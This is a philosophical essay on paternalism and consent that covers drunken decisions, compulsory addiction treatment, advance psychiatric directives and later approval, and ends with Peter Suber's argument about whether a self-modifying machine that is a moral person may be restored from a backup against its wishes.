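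Drunkenness, exhaustion and the influence of a persuasive salesman wear off within a few days, but ignorance, dementia and addiction don't. People may also fail to use the time to reconsider. Jeff Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses and found that few customers cancel. Some are no doubt happy with what they bought, but others may not have read the notice or may not want to admit a mistake. A waiting period before the commitment doesn't depend on people cancelling afterwards, so it is better suited to marriage than to buying a vacuum cleaner.

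### Does choosing to get drunk cover what one then chooses?

Martin chose to drink the whisky, so perhaps he should live with what he does while drunk. Some courts have taken this view. According to Story, in *A Treatise On The Law Of Contracts*, a drunk person once had to show that the other party had contrived the drunkenness to escape a contract, though the courts later dropped this requirement. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, reports that Alabama's court continued to distinguish drunkenness from insanity and held that drunkenness could not make a bargain void. Swain (2020), in *Without the Power to Drink or Contract*, finds that drunken contracts have never been easy to regulate, because they raise questions of both autonomy and responsibility.

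But Martin can't have agreed at seven to marry a woman he didn't meet until nine. By ordering a sixth drink, he risked doing something foolish, but he didn't agree to the result, just as someone who leaves his front door unlocked risks a burglary without agreeing to it.

The choice to drink authorizes a later drunken choice only if the drinker intended the first to lead to the second. Suppose Martin has wanted to marry his girlfriend for years, has bought a ring and drinks two whiskies to find the courage to ask her. His friends should leave him alone, because the proposal was part of his sober plan. If he then drinks two more and starts proposing to her sister, the plan gives his friends no reason to leave him alone, because it didn't include that proposal.

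Harm to other people is treated differently from harm to oneself. Mill says in *On Liberty* that the law should not ordinarily interfere with drunkenness. But he would allow the law to punish a man who gets drunk again after a conviction for drunken violence, because when drink makes someone violent, getting drunk is "a crime against others". In *DPP v Majewski* (1976), Britain's highest court held that voluntary drunkenness is no defence to assault. Some American states let juries consider voluntary drunkenness when deciding between murder and manslaughter, but it rarely excuses a killing altogether.

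It is consistent to punish Martin for an assault he commits while drunk and release him from a contract he signs while drunk, even though the conviction may seem to imply that his mind was working well enough to make a contract. Punishment and contracts raise different questions. A man whom Martin punches did nothing to bring on the risk, and Martin could have avoided it by drinking less, so it is fair to make Martin bear the consequences even if he could hardly think by then. A contract is supposed to give effect to what both parties want, and Martin's signature while drunk is poor evidence of what he wants.

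Whether the other party to a contract also deserves protection depends on what she knew. A dealer who sells a car to a man who can barely stand has taken a risk and has little reason to complain if the man cancels. Ingrid's seller had no such warning, so the law protects him. In both contract and criminal law, the drinker bears the consequences of drinking when they would otherwise fall on someone who couldn't have known.

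Someone who encourages the drinking has the weakest claim. In an Illinois case, a plasterer who had been drinking heavily since his brother's death four weeks earlier deeded a house to a saloon keeper in return for a promise of room and board for life. The court cancelled the deed after concluding that the saloon keeper had got him drunk on purpose. A similar concern appears in a draft penal code for India that Mill reprinted in 1838. The University of Utah's *John Stuart Mill* explains that the code set heavier penalties for helping a child, an insane person or an intoxicated person to commit suicide than for helping a competent adult.

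None of this obliges Martin's friends to give up every Saturday night to guard him. If he gets drunk every week and keeps needing rescue, they may fairly tell him to make other arrangements. He should also pay for the damage, including the registrar's wasted evening, but he still hasn't chosen the marriage.

### Addiction and the case for forced treatment

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan extended the argument from one night to a much longer period in *Denying Autonomy in Order to Create It* (2008). People with serious addictions, he argued, are not fully free, because their craving compels them. If a drug such as naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, could break the compulsion, doctors might be justified in imposing it for a time, even over a patient's objection, to restore her control. Caplan compared this with rehabilitation, where patients who have just lost the use of their limbs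 often refuse therapy and staff sometimes continue it anyway until the patients have had time to adjust.

Suppose Nadia is addicted to heroin and wishes she didn't want it. Suber, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, calls that wish a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. Caplan's proposal is most attractive if treatment would help her act on that wish. But Suber adds that people may have the wish and still want the drug more, in which case he thinks self-rescue is hopeless. If Nadia's wish to quit is faint, a doctor who acts on it may be treating the desire he prefers as what she really wants.

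Suber's conclusion is also too pessimistic, because circumstances can change how strongly people want things. In *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, Higgins and colleagues (1994) randomly assigned 40 patients to treatment with or without vouchers for cocaine-free urine samples. In the voucher group, 75 per cent completed 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others. People who respond this well to vouchers are not completely controlled by their cravings.

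In *Scientific and Conceptual Flaws of Coercive Treatment Models in Addiction* (2016), Uusitalo and van der Eijk make a related objection to forcing treatment on people to restore their control. They accept that addiction changes the brain and makes drug use hard to resist, but point out that people can reverse those changes through their own efforts. So a brain scan doesn't show that Nadia is unable to choose. The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu go further in *A Liberal Account of Addiction* (2010). They regard addictive desires as strong appetites for pleasure and think nobody has shown that such desires destroy autonomy.

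That may underestimate the difficulty Nadia faces, especially in withdrawal. But Caplan claims too much if he infers incompetence from the diagnosis. Nadia may be unable to decide about treatment while she is heavily sedated by heroin or frantic for the next dose, yet be able to explain the next afternoon why she doesn't want naltrexone. A doctor may hold her while she is sedated or frantic, for the same reason that Martin's friends may hold him. To keep her for three months, the doctor would need evidence that she still couldn't make the decision.

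The comparison with rehabilitation has another weakness. Staff who press an injured patient to do his exercises have good reason to think the exercises will help, but forced addiction treatment has a much poorer record.

### What compulsory treatment achieves

Werb and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Compulsory Drug Treatment*, searched for studies that measured the results of such treatment and found only nine good enough to include. Three found no significant benefit over the alternatives. Two had mixed results and no comparison group, two found that people committed more crime afterwards, and two found reductions in crime and drug use. The treatments ranged from 21 days in hospital to detention camps, so the review can't show how well a good programme would work, but it does show that no reliable evidence of success was available.

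A later review of 42 studies, *Effectiveness of Involuntary Treatment for Individuals With Substance Use Disorders* (Bahji et al., 2023), still found too little good evidence to support or reject involuntary treatment.

*Relapse to Opioid Use in Opioid-Dependent Individuals Released From Compulsory Drug Detention Centres* (Wegman, Altice and colleagues, 2017) followed opioid users in Malaysia. Half of those released from compulsory detention had relapsed within 31 days, compared with 352 days for those who had gone to voluntary methadone clinics. The researchers didn't assign people at random, and the clinics offered medication that the detention centres did not. The difference may therefore reflect methadone more than coercion, but it also suggests that locking people up without effective treatment does very little to restore competence.

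Forced treatment can also be dangerous. People lose their tolerance to opioids when they stop taking them, so a dose that Nadia managed in March could kill her in June. *Increased Risk of Death Immediately After Discharge From Compulsory Care for Substance Abuse* (Ledberg and Reitan, 2022) found that patients in Sweden were at particular risk of dying in the first weeks after release. Martin's friends don't expose him to a comparable risk by sending him to bed, provided that someone checks on him.

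Governments have nevertheless been expanding their powers. Alberta passed its Compassionate Intervention Act in 2025. Relatives, police officers and health workers can apply for an order, and a commission can require up to three months of treatment in a secure facility or six in the community. The main test is whether the person's addiction is likely to cause substantial harm to themselves or others. California had already added severe substance use disorder to its grounds for involuntary detention, and all its counties have had to apply the change since January 2026. People can be detained there if the disorder leaves them unable to meet basic needs, such as food, shelter, personal safety and necessary medical care.

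Danger to others can justify detention under the harm principle. But being a danger to oneself or living without shelter doesn't show that someone can't decide about treatment. Nadia could meet either standard while understanding exactly what she is refusing. Treating her for her own good anyway would be hard paternalism, and the authorities would need much better evidence that the treatment works.

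New Zealand's Substance Addiction (Compulsory Assessment and Treatment) Act 2017 comes closer to restoration, since one of its stated purposes is to restore a person's capacity to make informed decisions about treatment. It applies only if a severe addiction has severely impaired that capacity and suitable treatment is available. An order normally lasts up to 56 days, but if Nadia regains her capacity after ten, her doctors can no longer justify holding her to restore it. They can offer her methadone, a place to live and a way to reach help if she relapses, and she can refuse all of it.

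## Can consent given before or afterwards justify the intervention?

Nadia's doctors would have an easier decision if, on a good day, she had asked them to keep her in hospital whatever she said later. The best-known request of this kind comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, orders them to tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to free him. When he hears the song, he begs them to let him go, but they keep him tied up.

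### Odysseus and his crew

Dworkin thinks the crew are fairly well justified in refusing to release Odysseus. Odysseus may claim to have changed his mind, but this is the kind of change he wanted to guard against. The crew's case is stronger because his order is clear, he knows what the song will do to him, and the ship will soon be out of earshot.

The case of Ulysses and the Sirens gets harder if any of these details change. If he had only told the crew to look after him, they would have to guess whether he wanted to be tied up. If the song lasted ten years, they would be holding him for a decade on the strength of one morning's order. If he saw a rock ahead and shouted a warning, he would want them to listen, but with wax in their ears they couldn't tell the warning from a plea for release. Binding oneself in advance may also block good changes of mind.

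The law professor Bailey Kuklin (1992), in *Self-Paternalism in the Marketplace*, calls this kind of arrangement self-paternalism and lists the philosopher Jon Elster's criteria for it. A person who binds himself acts now to make a later decision more likely. He has to change something in the outside world, and doing so must be easier than resisting the temptation later. The ropes meet these criteria, but a silent vow to ignore the Sirens would not, because it changes nothing outside the person's mind.

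Suber gives the example of a living will in which a person asks others to coerce her for her own good if she becomes incompetent. He considers this less objectionable than ordinary paternalism because she has consented, though not when the coercion occurs. Dworkin sees something similar in voters who elect a government to raise taxes, knowing that they will resent their smaller pay packets. Suber warns that this reasoning applies only to people who actually agreed to be restrained, which excludes a motorcyclist who was outvoted on a helmet law.

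### Asking for psychiatric treatment in advance

In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a patient tells doctors to treat her during a future episode of illness even if she refuses at the time. Suppose Helen has bipolar disorder and becomes manic every year or two. She stops sleeping, gives away her savings and throws her tablets in the river, and afterwards she is horrified. While she is well, she writes that if this happens again, her doctors should take her into hospital and medicate her, however much she objects.

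Many people with bipolar disorder like the idea of self-binding. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of the 932 people with the disorder who completed it, 77 per cent thought self-binding was a good idea, as did 82 per cent of the 565 who gave a clear reason for their answer. Most supporters in this smaller group wrote that illness distorts their thinking. One gave staff permission to detain them when necessary and explained, "It gives back the power to me."

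Sixty-five people rejected the idea. About half had practical worries, such as a directive going out of date, and 26 believed their thinking during an episode was still valid. One person enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state, and feared a psychiatrist would press them to agree to treatment.

The survey may overstate support. Only 5.6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed it, and those who gave reasons were mostly white, female and well educated. Respondents were told that some people thought self-binding was a good idea, then asked, with no mention of force, whether others should respect a patient's care plan even if she no longer agreed with it. Someone could say yes because she wanted her doctors to keep to a plan that ruled out a particular drug. But a third of the 565 had experienced detention, so many of them knew what compulsory treatment was like. An earlier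 report on the survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found that people who had been through compulsory treatment were more interested in self-binding, as were people who trusted mental health services. It also found that 88 per cent of respondents wanted to plan their care in advance, though most had not done so.

### When a directive should take effect

Suppose that on Tuesday Helen has slept for three hours and is talking fast, but she can still describe her illness and the treatment, and explain why she would rather wait. By Friday she believes that her bank account refills itself overnight. She can no longer make the decision, so someone else has to, and her directive records what she wants. But people write these directives largely because treatment has come too late in the past, and Tuesday would be the time to prevent that. She is still competent on Tuesday, so forcing treatment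 on her then would be hard paternalism, unless her consent in January changes that.

Some writers would let doctors enforce a directive even if the patient can still decide. Most people in the survey seemed to assume that it would apply only once they could no longer decide, and few worried that doctors would act too early. A soft paternalist could still let the directive oblige her doctors to assess her on Tuesday and to call the sister she named in it, who might persuade her to take a tablet.

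Gergel and colleagues report that laws in parts of Europe, North America and Australasia have begun to provide for self-binding directives. The Netherlands, for example, allows them. The UK's *Mental Health Act 2025*, which reforms the law in England and Wales, is more cautious. Section 44 introduces advance choice documents, in which a competent person records her decisions, wishes or feelings about future psychiatric admission or treatment. These apply only if she lacks capacity at the time, so Helen's would count on Friday but not on Tuesday. Health authorities must arrange information about these documents and help for people they think should have it. They must also bear in mind the benefits of writing one within a year of leaving hospital.

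The Act requires doctors to consider Helen's written statement, along with her other wishes and the alternatives, but not to do what she asked. An advance refusal has more force. If Helen has validly refused a drug in advance, a doctor may give it to her in detention only with a "compelling reason" and a second doctor's certificate, except in an emergency. But the doctor has a compelling reason whenever no other appropriate treatment is available or she has refused all the others too. The same test applies to detained patients who are competent and refuse, so the Act goes further than soft paternalism unless the patient endangers someone else. The Act became law on 18 December 2025, but according to *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*, these provisions were not among those due to start then or in February 2026.

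### When the later refusal is competent

*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) discusses patients who ask for compulsory care because they don't trust themselves to stay in hospital voluntarily. Borderline personality disorder involves rapid mood changes and self-destructive impulses. Psychiatrists in Stockholm described patients who came to emergency units in a crisis and would accept admission only if the hospital detained them.

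Lundahl and colleagues think doctors should say no. Unlike Helen on Friday, these patients can usually decide about treatment, both when they ask for detention and when they later want to leave. Holding such a patient to her request would make her a "prisoner of her previous self". One might defend the contract by saying that the request expresses what she really wants, but Lundahl and colleagues reply that doctors can rarely tell which of two conflicting desires is more authentic. They suspect that people call a desire inauthentic because they dislike its consequences.

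They also doubt that detention helps, because they find no evidence that hospital admission protects these patients from suicide and warn that taking over a patient's decisions may leave her less able to cope with the next crisis. Their evidence has gaps. The research on competence used small samples, two of the studies they cite on the dangers of hospital care did not specifically examine compulsory care for this disorder, and they admit that one night's detention may not have the same bad effects. They would still not let doctors detain someone merely because her competence was in doubt. A soft paternalist could allow detention for a few hours to find out whether she is competent, and would not need a Ulysses contract to justify it.

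A competent person's earlier request can still justify a milder intervention. Dworkin mentions a man who knows that he breaks his resolutions and asks a friend to refuse his later requests. Suppose he gives the friend his cigarettes to keep until morning, then asks for them back at ten in the evening. The friend may keep them until morning, as agreed, because the man can still walk to the shop and buy more. His earlier request would not justify locking the front door as well.

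### Why should January overrule April?

People can normally revoke decisions about their own lives. If Helen makes a will in January and another in March, the second one counts. An advance directive seems to reverse this, because a directive she wrote in January can overrule what she says in April.

But her doctors can follow the last decision she made while competent, whether or not it is the older one. If she tears up the directive in February, when she is well, she revokes it, even if she wrote "irrevocable" at the top. But tearing it up in April, while she believes that her bank account refills itself, doesn't revoke it. The same rule applies to the respondent who enjoys being manic. If that person decides while well to refuse treatment for mania, doctors should follow the refusal, at least while nobody else is in danger.

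In *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, Dominic Wilkinson (2023) questions whether the earlier and later decisions belong to the same person in the way that matters. He builds on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that a person continues to exist through physical and psychological connections, such as memories and character traits. These connections come in degrees, so a boy who starts smoking may be only weakly connected to the man who falls ill fifty years later. Parfit concluded that we should prevent people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others.

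On Wilkinson's version, the case for intervening gets stronger as the connection between the person's earlier and later selves gets weaker. He imagines James, a man in his late fifties who refuses a Covid vaccine because he thinks it contains a microchip. If James couldn't decide for himself, nobody would let his mother refuse it for him for that reason. But the James who may soon fall ill is closely connected to the James who refuses, so Wilkinson leaves the choice to him. Wilkinson is more willing to overrule John, who in his twenties made decisions by rolling dice and signed a refusal of resuscitation because of a roll. John later gave up the dice and forgot the form, and at fifty he collapses at a party. Wilkinson suggests that old directives might stop being binding if nobody has reviewed them.

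He seems right about John, though a simpler reason is that the form is poor evidence of what John wants now, because he made the decision in a way he has long since abandoned. Oddly, as Wilkinson acknowledges, the theory also gives others more reason to stop a choice that would leave someone alive but damaged than one that would kill him soon, because if he dies there is no later self to suffer.

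It would also give Helen's directive less support than one might expect. If Helen in April is rather like a different person from Helen in June, her doctors may stop her from giving away money that she will need in June. But then her consent in January is also rather like someone else's, and nobody can agree to an injection on behalf of a stranger. Wilkinson himself limits what others may do for a future self. Doctors may not force major surgery on a patient to protect the person she will become, just as nobody may force a man to give part of his liver to his brother. His theory might therefore let doctors freeze Helen's bank account more readily than medicate her. The directive makes more sense if Helen is one person throughout, who loses an ability in April and regains it by June.

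### Approval afterwards

Martin never asked anyone to lock him in, so his friends can only hope that he will thank them. Dworkin calls this later approval "future-oriented consent", and describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will come to see their wisdom. Alan Stone called a similar idea in psychiatry the "thank you theory". Unlike hypothetical consent, a person actually gives this approval, but it comes too late to authorise the intervention. If Martin dies in an accident on his way home in the morning, before he can thank anyone, his death doesn't make it wrong to have locked him in. At midnight his friends can rely only on what they expect him to say.

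Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London investigated how often psychiatric patients later approve of treatment decisions made for them. They studied 350 consecutive admissions in 2006 and 2007, interviewed 200 patients and judged that 115 of these lacked capacity to make the main treatment decision. They saw 94 of the 115 again after a month, or at discharge if that came sooner. By then 35 had regained capacity, and 29 of them (83 per cent) thought that others had made the right decisions on their behalf. The hospital had admitted 21 of the 35 under compulsory powers, and 17 of those 21 agreed that the doctors' decisions had been right for them. Among patients who still lacked capacity and could answer the question, only 41 per cent approved.

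The 83 per cent is therefore a share of only 35 people, a tenth of the original group. The researchers did not interview 150 patients on admission, and another 21 refused a second interview or had already gone home. If those 21 regained capacity at the same rate as the others, about eight did so, and if all eight disapproved, the share approving would fall to 29 out of 43, or 67 per cent. Some patients may also have agreed because they thought it would get them home sooner, although the researchers told them it would make no difference. In another British study, by Stefan Priebe and colleagues, only 40 per cent of patients thought a year later that their involuntary admission was justified, but the researchers did not know which of them had capacity when they answered.

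A more basic problem with the Maudsley result is that the capacity test may itself have kept some critics of treatment out of the recovered group. The test included appreciation, so a patient who still denied being ill was less likely to pass it, and she was also unlikely to think that the doctors were right to treat her. The researchers assessed capacity before asking for opinions, which kept the opinions from influencing their judgement but would not have prevented this effect.

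In *Should paramedics ever accept patients' refusal of treatment or further assessment?*, Halvor Nordby (2013) wants ambulance crews to ask in advance what a patient will say when she has calmed down. His example is a woman with severe chest pains at an airport gate. She refused a heart tracing because her plane was leaving in 45 minutes and she believed her career depended on a meeting. The paramedics explained the danger, but she still refused. Then one of them asked whether her career mattered more to her than her children, and whether she was willing to risk leaving them orphans. She agreed to the test and missed her flight. Doctors found nothing wrong with her heart, but two months later she wrote to thank the crew.

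Nordby does not think the patient's thanks justified the paramedics' actions. He thinks they were right because they had reason to doubt her autonomy and to fear serious harm, and would have been right even if she had stayed angry. This is sensible, but his example is weak evidence for the method, since patients who resent such treatment may not write to the crew afterwards. The woman may also have been competent all along. She had the facts and a reason for refusing, and the crew only put harsh pressure on her, which is much easier to justify than holding her down. Paramedics who try to imagine what a patient will say later may imagine her agreeing with them. They should be able to point to something about her, such as what she has said about her children, and not just to what they would want in her place.

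### Approval that the treatment produced

An intervention that changes a person can also change what she thinks of it. Suppose a sect takes in a lonely student, keeps her from her family for six months and teaches her to distrust her own doubts. She thanks them warmly. Her gratitude is very weak evidence that they did her any good, because they would have produced it whether or not they had.

A person's later approval of an intervention is evidence that it was justified only to the extent that she would be less likely to approve if it had been wrong by the standards she held before it began. One test is whether, in that case, she would now be able to see that it was wrong and say so.

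We can put numbers on this for Martin. Before he wakes up, suppose there is an even chance that his friends did what he would have wanted. If they did, there is a 90 per cent chance that he will approve. If they didn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that he will approve anyway, perhaps to keep the peace. The probability that they were right, given that he approves, is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

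If the student would thank the sect 95 times in 100 whether it was right or wrong, the same calculation gives a 0.5 probability that it was right, so her thanks are no evidence either way.

Sobering up passes the test easily, because locking a door doesn't change Martin's opinions. If his friends had kept Daniel from the wedding he had planned for a year, he would have woken up furious. But Martin may not remember the evening, so his friends have to tell him honestly what happened. If they leave out that he and Carla had known each other for years, his approval is worth much less.

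Treating a psychosis is less clear, because the treatment is supposed to change what the patient believes. Suppose Helen also thought in April that her neighbours were poisoning her. Once medication has removed that belief, she naturally thinks better of the doctors who prescribed it. Her approval can still count if the drug has restored her ability to judge evidence and has not just made her docile. She can then judge whether her old suspicions had any basis, and she can be glad of the drug while condemning the way the nurses held her down. Six of the 35 recovered patients at the Maudsley did not say that the right decisions had been made, so treatment had evidently not made criticism impossible.

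Someone outside the hospital should ask Helen for her opinion after she has gone home, when agreeing can no longer help her leave. Her January directive is also useful, because the treatment she received in April can't have caused what she wrote. If she asked for the treatment beforehand and approves of it afterwards, her doctors have much better evidence than her thanks alone.

Indoctrination fails the test because it removes the doubts that the student would need in order to object. She might regain them after a year away from the sect, and if she still approved then, her opinion would start to count. If the sect took in a man who was drinking himself to death, got him sober and then converted him, the treatment and the conversion would have to be judged separately. His thanks for the treatment could be good evidence even though his thanks for the conversion were worthless as evidence.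 Failing the test doesn't show that an intervention was wrong. Ida's later gratitude may prove little about her schooling, but her teachers can still point out that she has learned to read.

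## What changes when a machine has made itself incompetent?

Helen's medication took weeks to change what she believed, and the sect took months to convert the student. A machine that could rewrite its own program might instantly change its beliefs, its abilities and its opinion of the change. Suber wrote *Saving Machines From Themselves* about this possibility and posted it online on 30 November 2001. He intended it for a book, *Essays on Self-Modifying Media*, but the project fell through. Harvard's repository lists it as a working paper.

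Suber, who had already written about legal systems that amend their own rules, compares a self-modifying machine to Canada, which could not amend its own constitution until 1982. Canadians described the change as becoming sovereign in their own land. Suber thinks a mind that could revise itself would gain a similar independence but would also have new ways to ruin itself.

### A precise tool and poor knowledge

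Suber calls self-modification deep when it changes the structures that produce one's own abilities, desires and character. Drinking coffee is a shallow change because it only makes a person more alert for a while. Deep changes might let someone count two hundred objects at a glance, switch off her hearing as easily as she shuts her eyes, or believe whatever she liked. Suber leaves open whether education is deep or shallow.

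People can change themselves deeply with drugs and surgery, but their tools are crude and they know little about where to apply them. A machine could edit its program exactly and still not know what an edit would do to its mind. It could probably work out how to enlarge its memory, but to tell funnier jokes it would have to experiment, and Suber thinks experimenting on one's own code is about as dangerous as experimenting on one's own brain. He focuses on machines at this stage because the risk will fall as they come to understand themselves.

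He also assumes that the machine is a moral person that has desires, can be satisfied or frustrated by its experiences, and passes every fair test of personhood. He did not think any machine in 2001 met this description, but the argument depends on the assumption because nobody can act paternalistically towards a thing that has no good of its own.

Suppose Otto is such a machine. It composes symphonies at home, so its mistakes endanger only itself. If it were flying an airliner, the harm principle would give others a separate reason to stop it from experimenting.

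Suber says Otto could do itself harm that is easily triggered, inadvertent, instantaneous, severe, irrevocable and destructive of competence. Otto might delete one bracket by accident, and its program would run the altered line at once. Suber argues that a small mistake could do great damage even to a mind built as a network of many small connections, because Otto could also edit the commands that create and govern the network. This is a reply to the possible objection that such a mind would lose its abilities gradually instead of crashing.

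People can harm themselves in most of these ways too, but they rarely face all of them together. Martin gets drunk over an evening and could stop after the third glass, whereas Otto could lose its ability to think clearly, to notice that anything is wrong and to fix it all at once. Suber remarks that human life would be very different if infancy or coma were "just a slip-of-the-keyboard away".

### One edit, three outcomes

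With a back-up, an earlier copy of Otto, others could restore him if an edit goes wrong. Suber thinks this does not solve the moral problem, because someone still has to decide when an edit has gone wrong.

Suppose Otto has something like migraine. For about three days a month, a state it hates spreads through its thinking and stops it from composing. It finds code that seems to produce the pain and deletes four lines of it. Its friend Mira has a backup from that morning.

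Otto is now incompetent. The pain has stopped, but Otto can no longer follow a question to the end. It says yes both when Mira offers to restore it and when she offers to leave it alone. Suber thinks we might use the back-up to restore the machine's competence, and he compares this with his human examples, from the unsafe bridge to the drunk friend. Only the drunk friend is a close match, because he too has lost an ability he had a few hours earlier.

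**Otto is competent but has new values.** The pain has stopped and Otto thinks as clearly as ever, but it has lost interest in music and wants to study bees. It remembers what music meant to it, understands Mira's offer to restore it, and refuses. Suber compares restoring it to deprogramming the Methodist who became a Muslim. Mira may think that this morning's Otto would have been appalled, but the current Otto is competent and disagrees.

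Fraud could invalidate a machine's consent, as it could a convert's. Suber counts an edit as self-modification even if another machine performs it at Otto's request, so Otto might have bought its cure from a specialist who knew the cure would end Otto's love of music but didn't say so. Otto's consent to the edit would then be invalid. But that wouldn't entitle Mira to restore Otto by force, since Otto is competent now and she can tell it about the fraud. Otto may then demand its old mind back, or keep the bees and demand a refund.

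**Otto is competent but worse off.** Otto now has migraines twice as often, but it can hear harmonies it never heard before and thinks the exchange is worth it. Suber says restoring Otto would substitute our judgement of its well-being for its own, which he considers even more paternalistic than reversing a change of values. For a soft paternalist, this difference in degree doesn't matter, because Otto is competent in both cases and Mira must leave it alone.

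Suber's migraine example is harder to classify. His machine botches the cure and is left unable to stop bringing on headaches, which it still finds unbearable. If Otto were in this state and asked for help, Mira could restore it without overriding any choice. But suppose it hates the pain, refuses the back-up and can't see the conflict when she points it out. It would then seem unable to reason about this decision, even if it could still discuss bees or harmony well, and she could treat it as incompetent to decide about the back-up.

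### Chains of changed desires

A machine like Otto may edit its code to satisfy desire A and, as a side effect, come to want B. It then makes further changes to get B and ends up wanting C. Suber calls this "desire surfing". He sees no reason why such a series should ever stop, or why it should avoid desires that the machine would once have found abhorrent.

For example, Otto might want to be free of pain, and the cure might leave it with a strong wish for quiet. It might then remove its hearing, which makes it want to be alone, so it deletes its memories of its friends. Otto as it was that morning would have been horrified by the result, but each later version was content with its next step.

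If someone else did this to Otto, it would be a terrible wrong, but Suber thinks Otto's consent makes the difference. Otto agreed to each change before it happened, so his consent wasn't a product of that change. Suber adds that many sensible adults have become people their younger selves would have deplored, and are glad of it. He doesn't think paternalists may stop the series of changes as long as each decision is competent and affects only the machine itself.

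Otto agreed to delete four lines to be rid of its pain. It did not foresee that the deletion would also make it long for quiet, so its consent covered the edit and perhaps the risk of side effects, but not the new desire itself. If Otto may keep that desire, it is because Otto is competent now and wants to keep it.

Suber partly recognises the difficulty in a note. He writes that if Otto wants quiet only because of amateur surgery on itself, one could treat the consents that arise from that desire as based on mistake or coercion. Every desire after the first in such a chain comes from amateur surgery, though, so a paternalist could undo his rule by using the note to invalidate every later step.

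According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of autonomy often set two kinds of conditions. Competency conditions require abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions require that a person's desires be in some sense her own. Suber relies on an authenticity condition in his note, since he questions where the desire came from even if Otto can think perfectly well.

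In the philosopher John Christman's theory of autonomy, the origin of a desire matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that the theory can explain why a brainwashed person is not autonomous in what she has been made to want. But the theory has trouble with someone who endorses a desire and objects only to how she acquired it. Otto could easily be in this position, regretting that it edited itself so carelessly but still loving quiet.

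People also acquire desires by accident. A man who gets on the wrong train may fall in love with the town where it stops and move there. Nobody would send him home just because he got there by mistake. So it seems better to treat Suber's note as a reason to examine Otto than as a reason to reverse the edit. Mira should check whether Otto can still think critically about its wish for quiet, imagine giving it up and understand what it will lose by removing its hearing. If it can, the origin of the wish gives her no right to interfere. If the edit has left Otto unable to question that wish, Otto is incompetent to make the next decision, even if its other abilities are intact.

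Otto's speed gives Mira a further reason to check. The man from the train has months to discover that the town is dull in winter, but Otto could remove its hearing, its sociability and its friends within a few hours. A pause between edits would give it time to find out what each one had done. Mira may ask for a pause, or briefly impose one if she has real doubts about Otto's competence. But if she makes a clearly competent Otto wait for its own good, she is a hard paternalist, though a mild one.

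### What the machine wants to want

Otto might also use its power to change desires it wishes it didn't have. Frankfurt, whose distinction between first- and second-order desires Suber used to discuss addiction, connects such wishes with freedom. In a passage quoted by Pomona College, he says that a person exercises freedom of the will in securing "the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions", which are wishes for a particular desire to be the one that moves us to act.

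People find this conformity hard to achieve. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is easily distracted at work and wishes that he wanted to work. The wish isn't enough to motivate him, so he undergoes conditioning that makes him want to work. Most people would probably say the new desire is really his, since he planned for it.

Kammerer (2020), in *Self-building technologies*, imagines a milder method. Emma loves her husband, but she keeps falling for handsome strangers and then resents him. She buys an app for her augmented-reality glasses that makes attractive faces look plainer. The app leaves her taste for handsome men intact but keeps the sight of them from triggering it, and she can take the glasses off. Otto might try something similar before it edits itself. If loud brass sets off its migraines, it could filter out that sound without changing the rest of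 its mind.

Suber points out that carrying out self-reform would be much easier for an editing machine than for a person. An alcoholic can learn from others how to stop drinking, but she needs the will to do it every day. It might be very hard for a machine to discover which lines of code produced its craving, but it could then change them without any struggle.

If self-modification tended to strengthen second-order desires, preventing it would leave machines with cravings they wanted to lose, which would be a strong argument against paternalism. Suber rejects this argument because a machine will edit itself to suit whichever desire is stronger. A machine that wants to quit drinking more than it wants to drink will remove the craving. If its desire to drink is stronger, it will leave the craving alone, or it may remove the wish to quit because that wish makes it feel guilty.

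The strength of a desire also varies from hour to hour, which Suber's account leaves out. An alcoholic who wants to stop only on Sunday mornings will probably drink again by Monday, but a machine with the right edit ready needs to want to stop for only a minute. A minute of wanting to continue would also be enough for it to delete its wish to quit. Suber is right that second-order desires don't settle the matter, but this variation gives Otto a good reason to impose a delay on itself. It could allow an edit to run only after requesting it on three separate days.

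We also have a reason not to give second-order desires too much authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that manipulation or oppression can distort a person's judgements about her desires as much as the desires themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hypnotist who tampers with someone's second-order desires. Otto could do the same to itself by accident. If one edit made it both love quiet and approve of loving quiet, its approval would be very weak evidence about whether the edit was a good idea, for the same reason that the student's thanks were weak evidence about the sect. Mira would learn more by testing whether Otto can still reason.

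### Advance instructions and changes that expire

Otto could make Mira's decision easier by leaving instructions before it edits itself. Suber says that if a machine agrees in advance to be restored after a botched edit, and defines "botched" clearly enough, restoring it is permissible and compassionate. Without a clear definition, the rescuers would be following their own will instead of the machine's.

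Otto could instruct Mira, "Restore me if, an hour after the edit, I cannot explain what I changed and what I may lose by keeping it." This is better than "Restore me if I am no longer myself," which leaves Mira to decide what counts as Otto. Otto could also write the questions and record its own answers before the edit.

Suppose Otto also writes, "Restore me if I stop caring about music." The edit turns it into a clear-headed student of bees, which refuses to go back. Suber's remarks on advance consent don't settle this case. But the edited machine is competent, so it can revoke its earlier instruction, just as Helen can tear up her directive while she is well. Otto may find this frustrating, because it might want to try out a different character for a week and would feel safer if it could force its later self to return. But Mira would have to force that later self, which would understand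 exactly what she was taking away.

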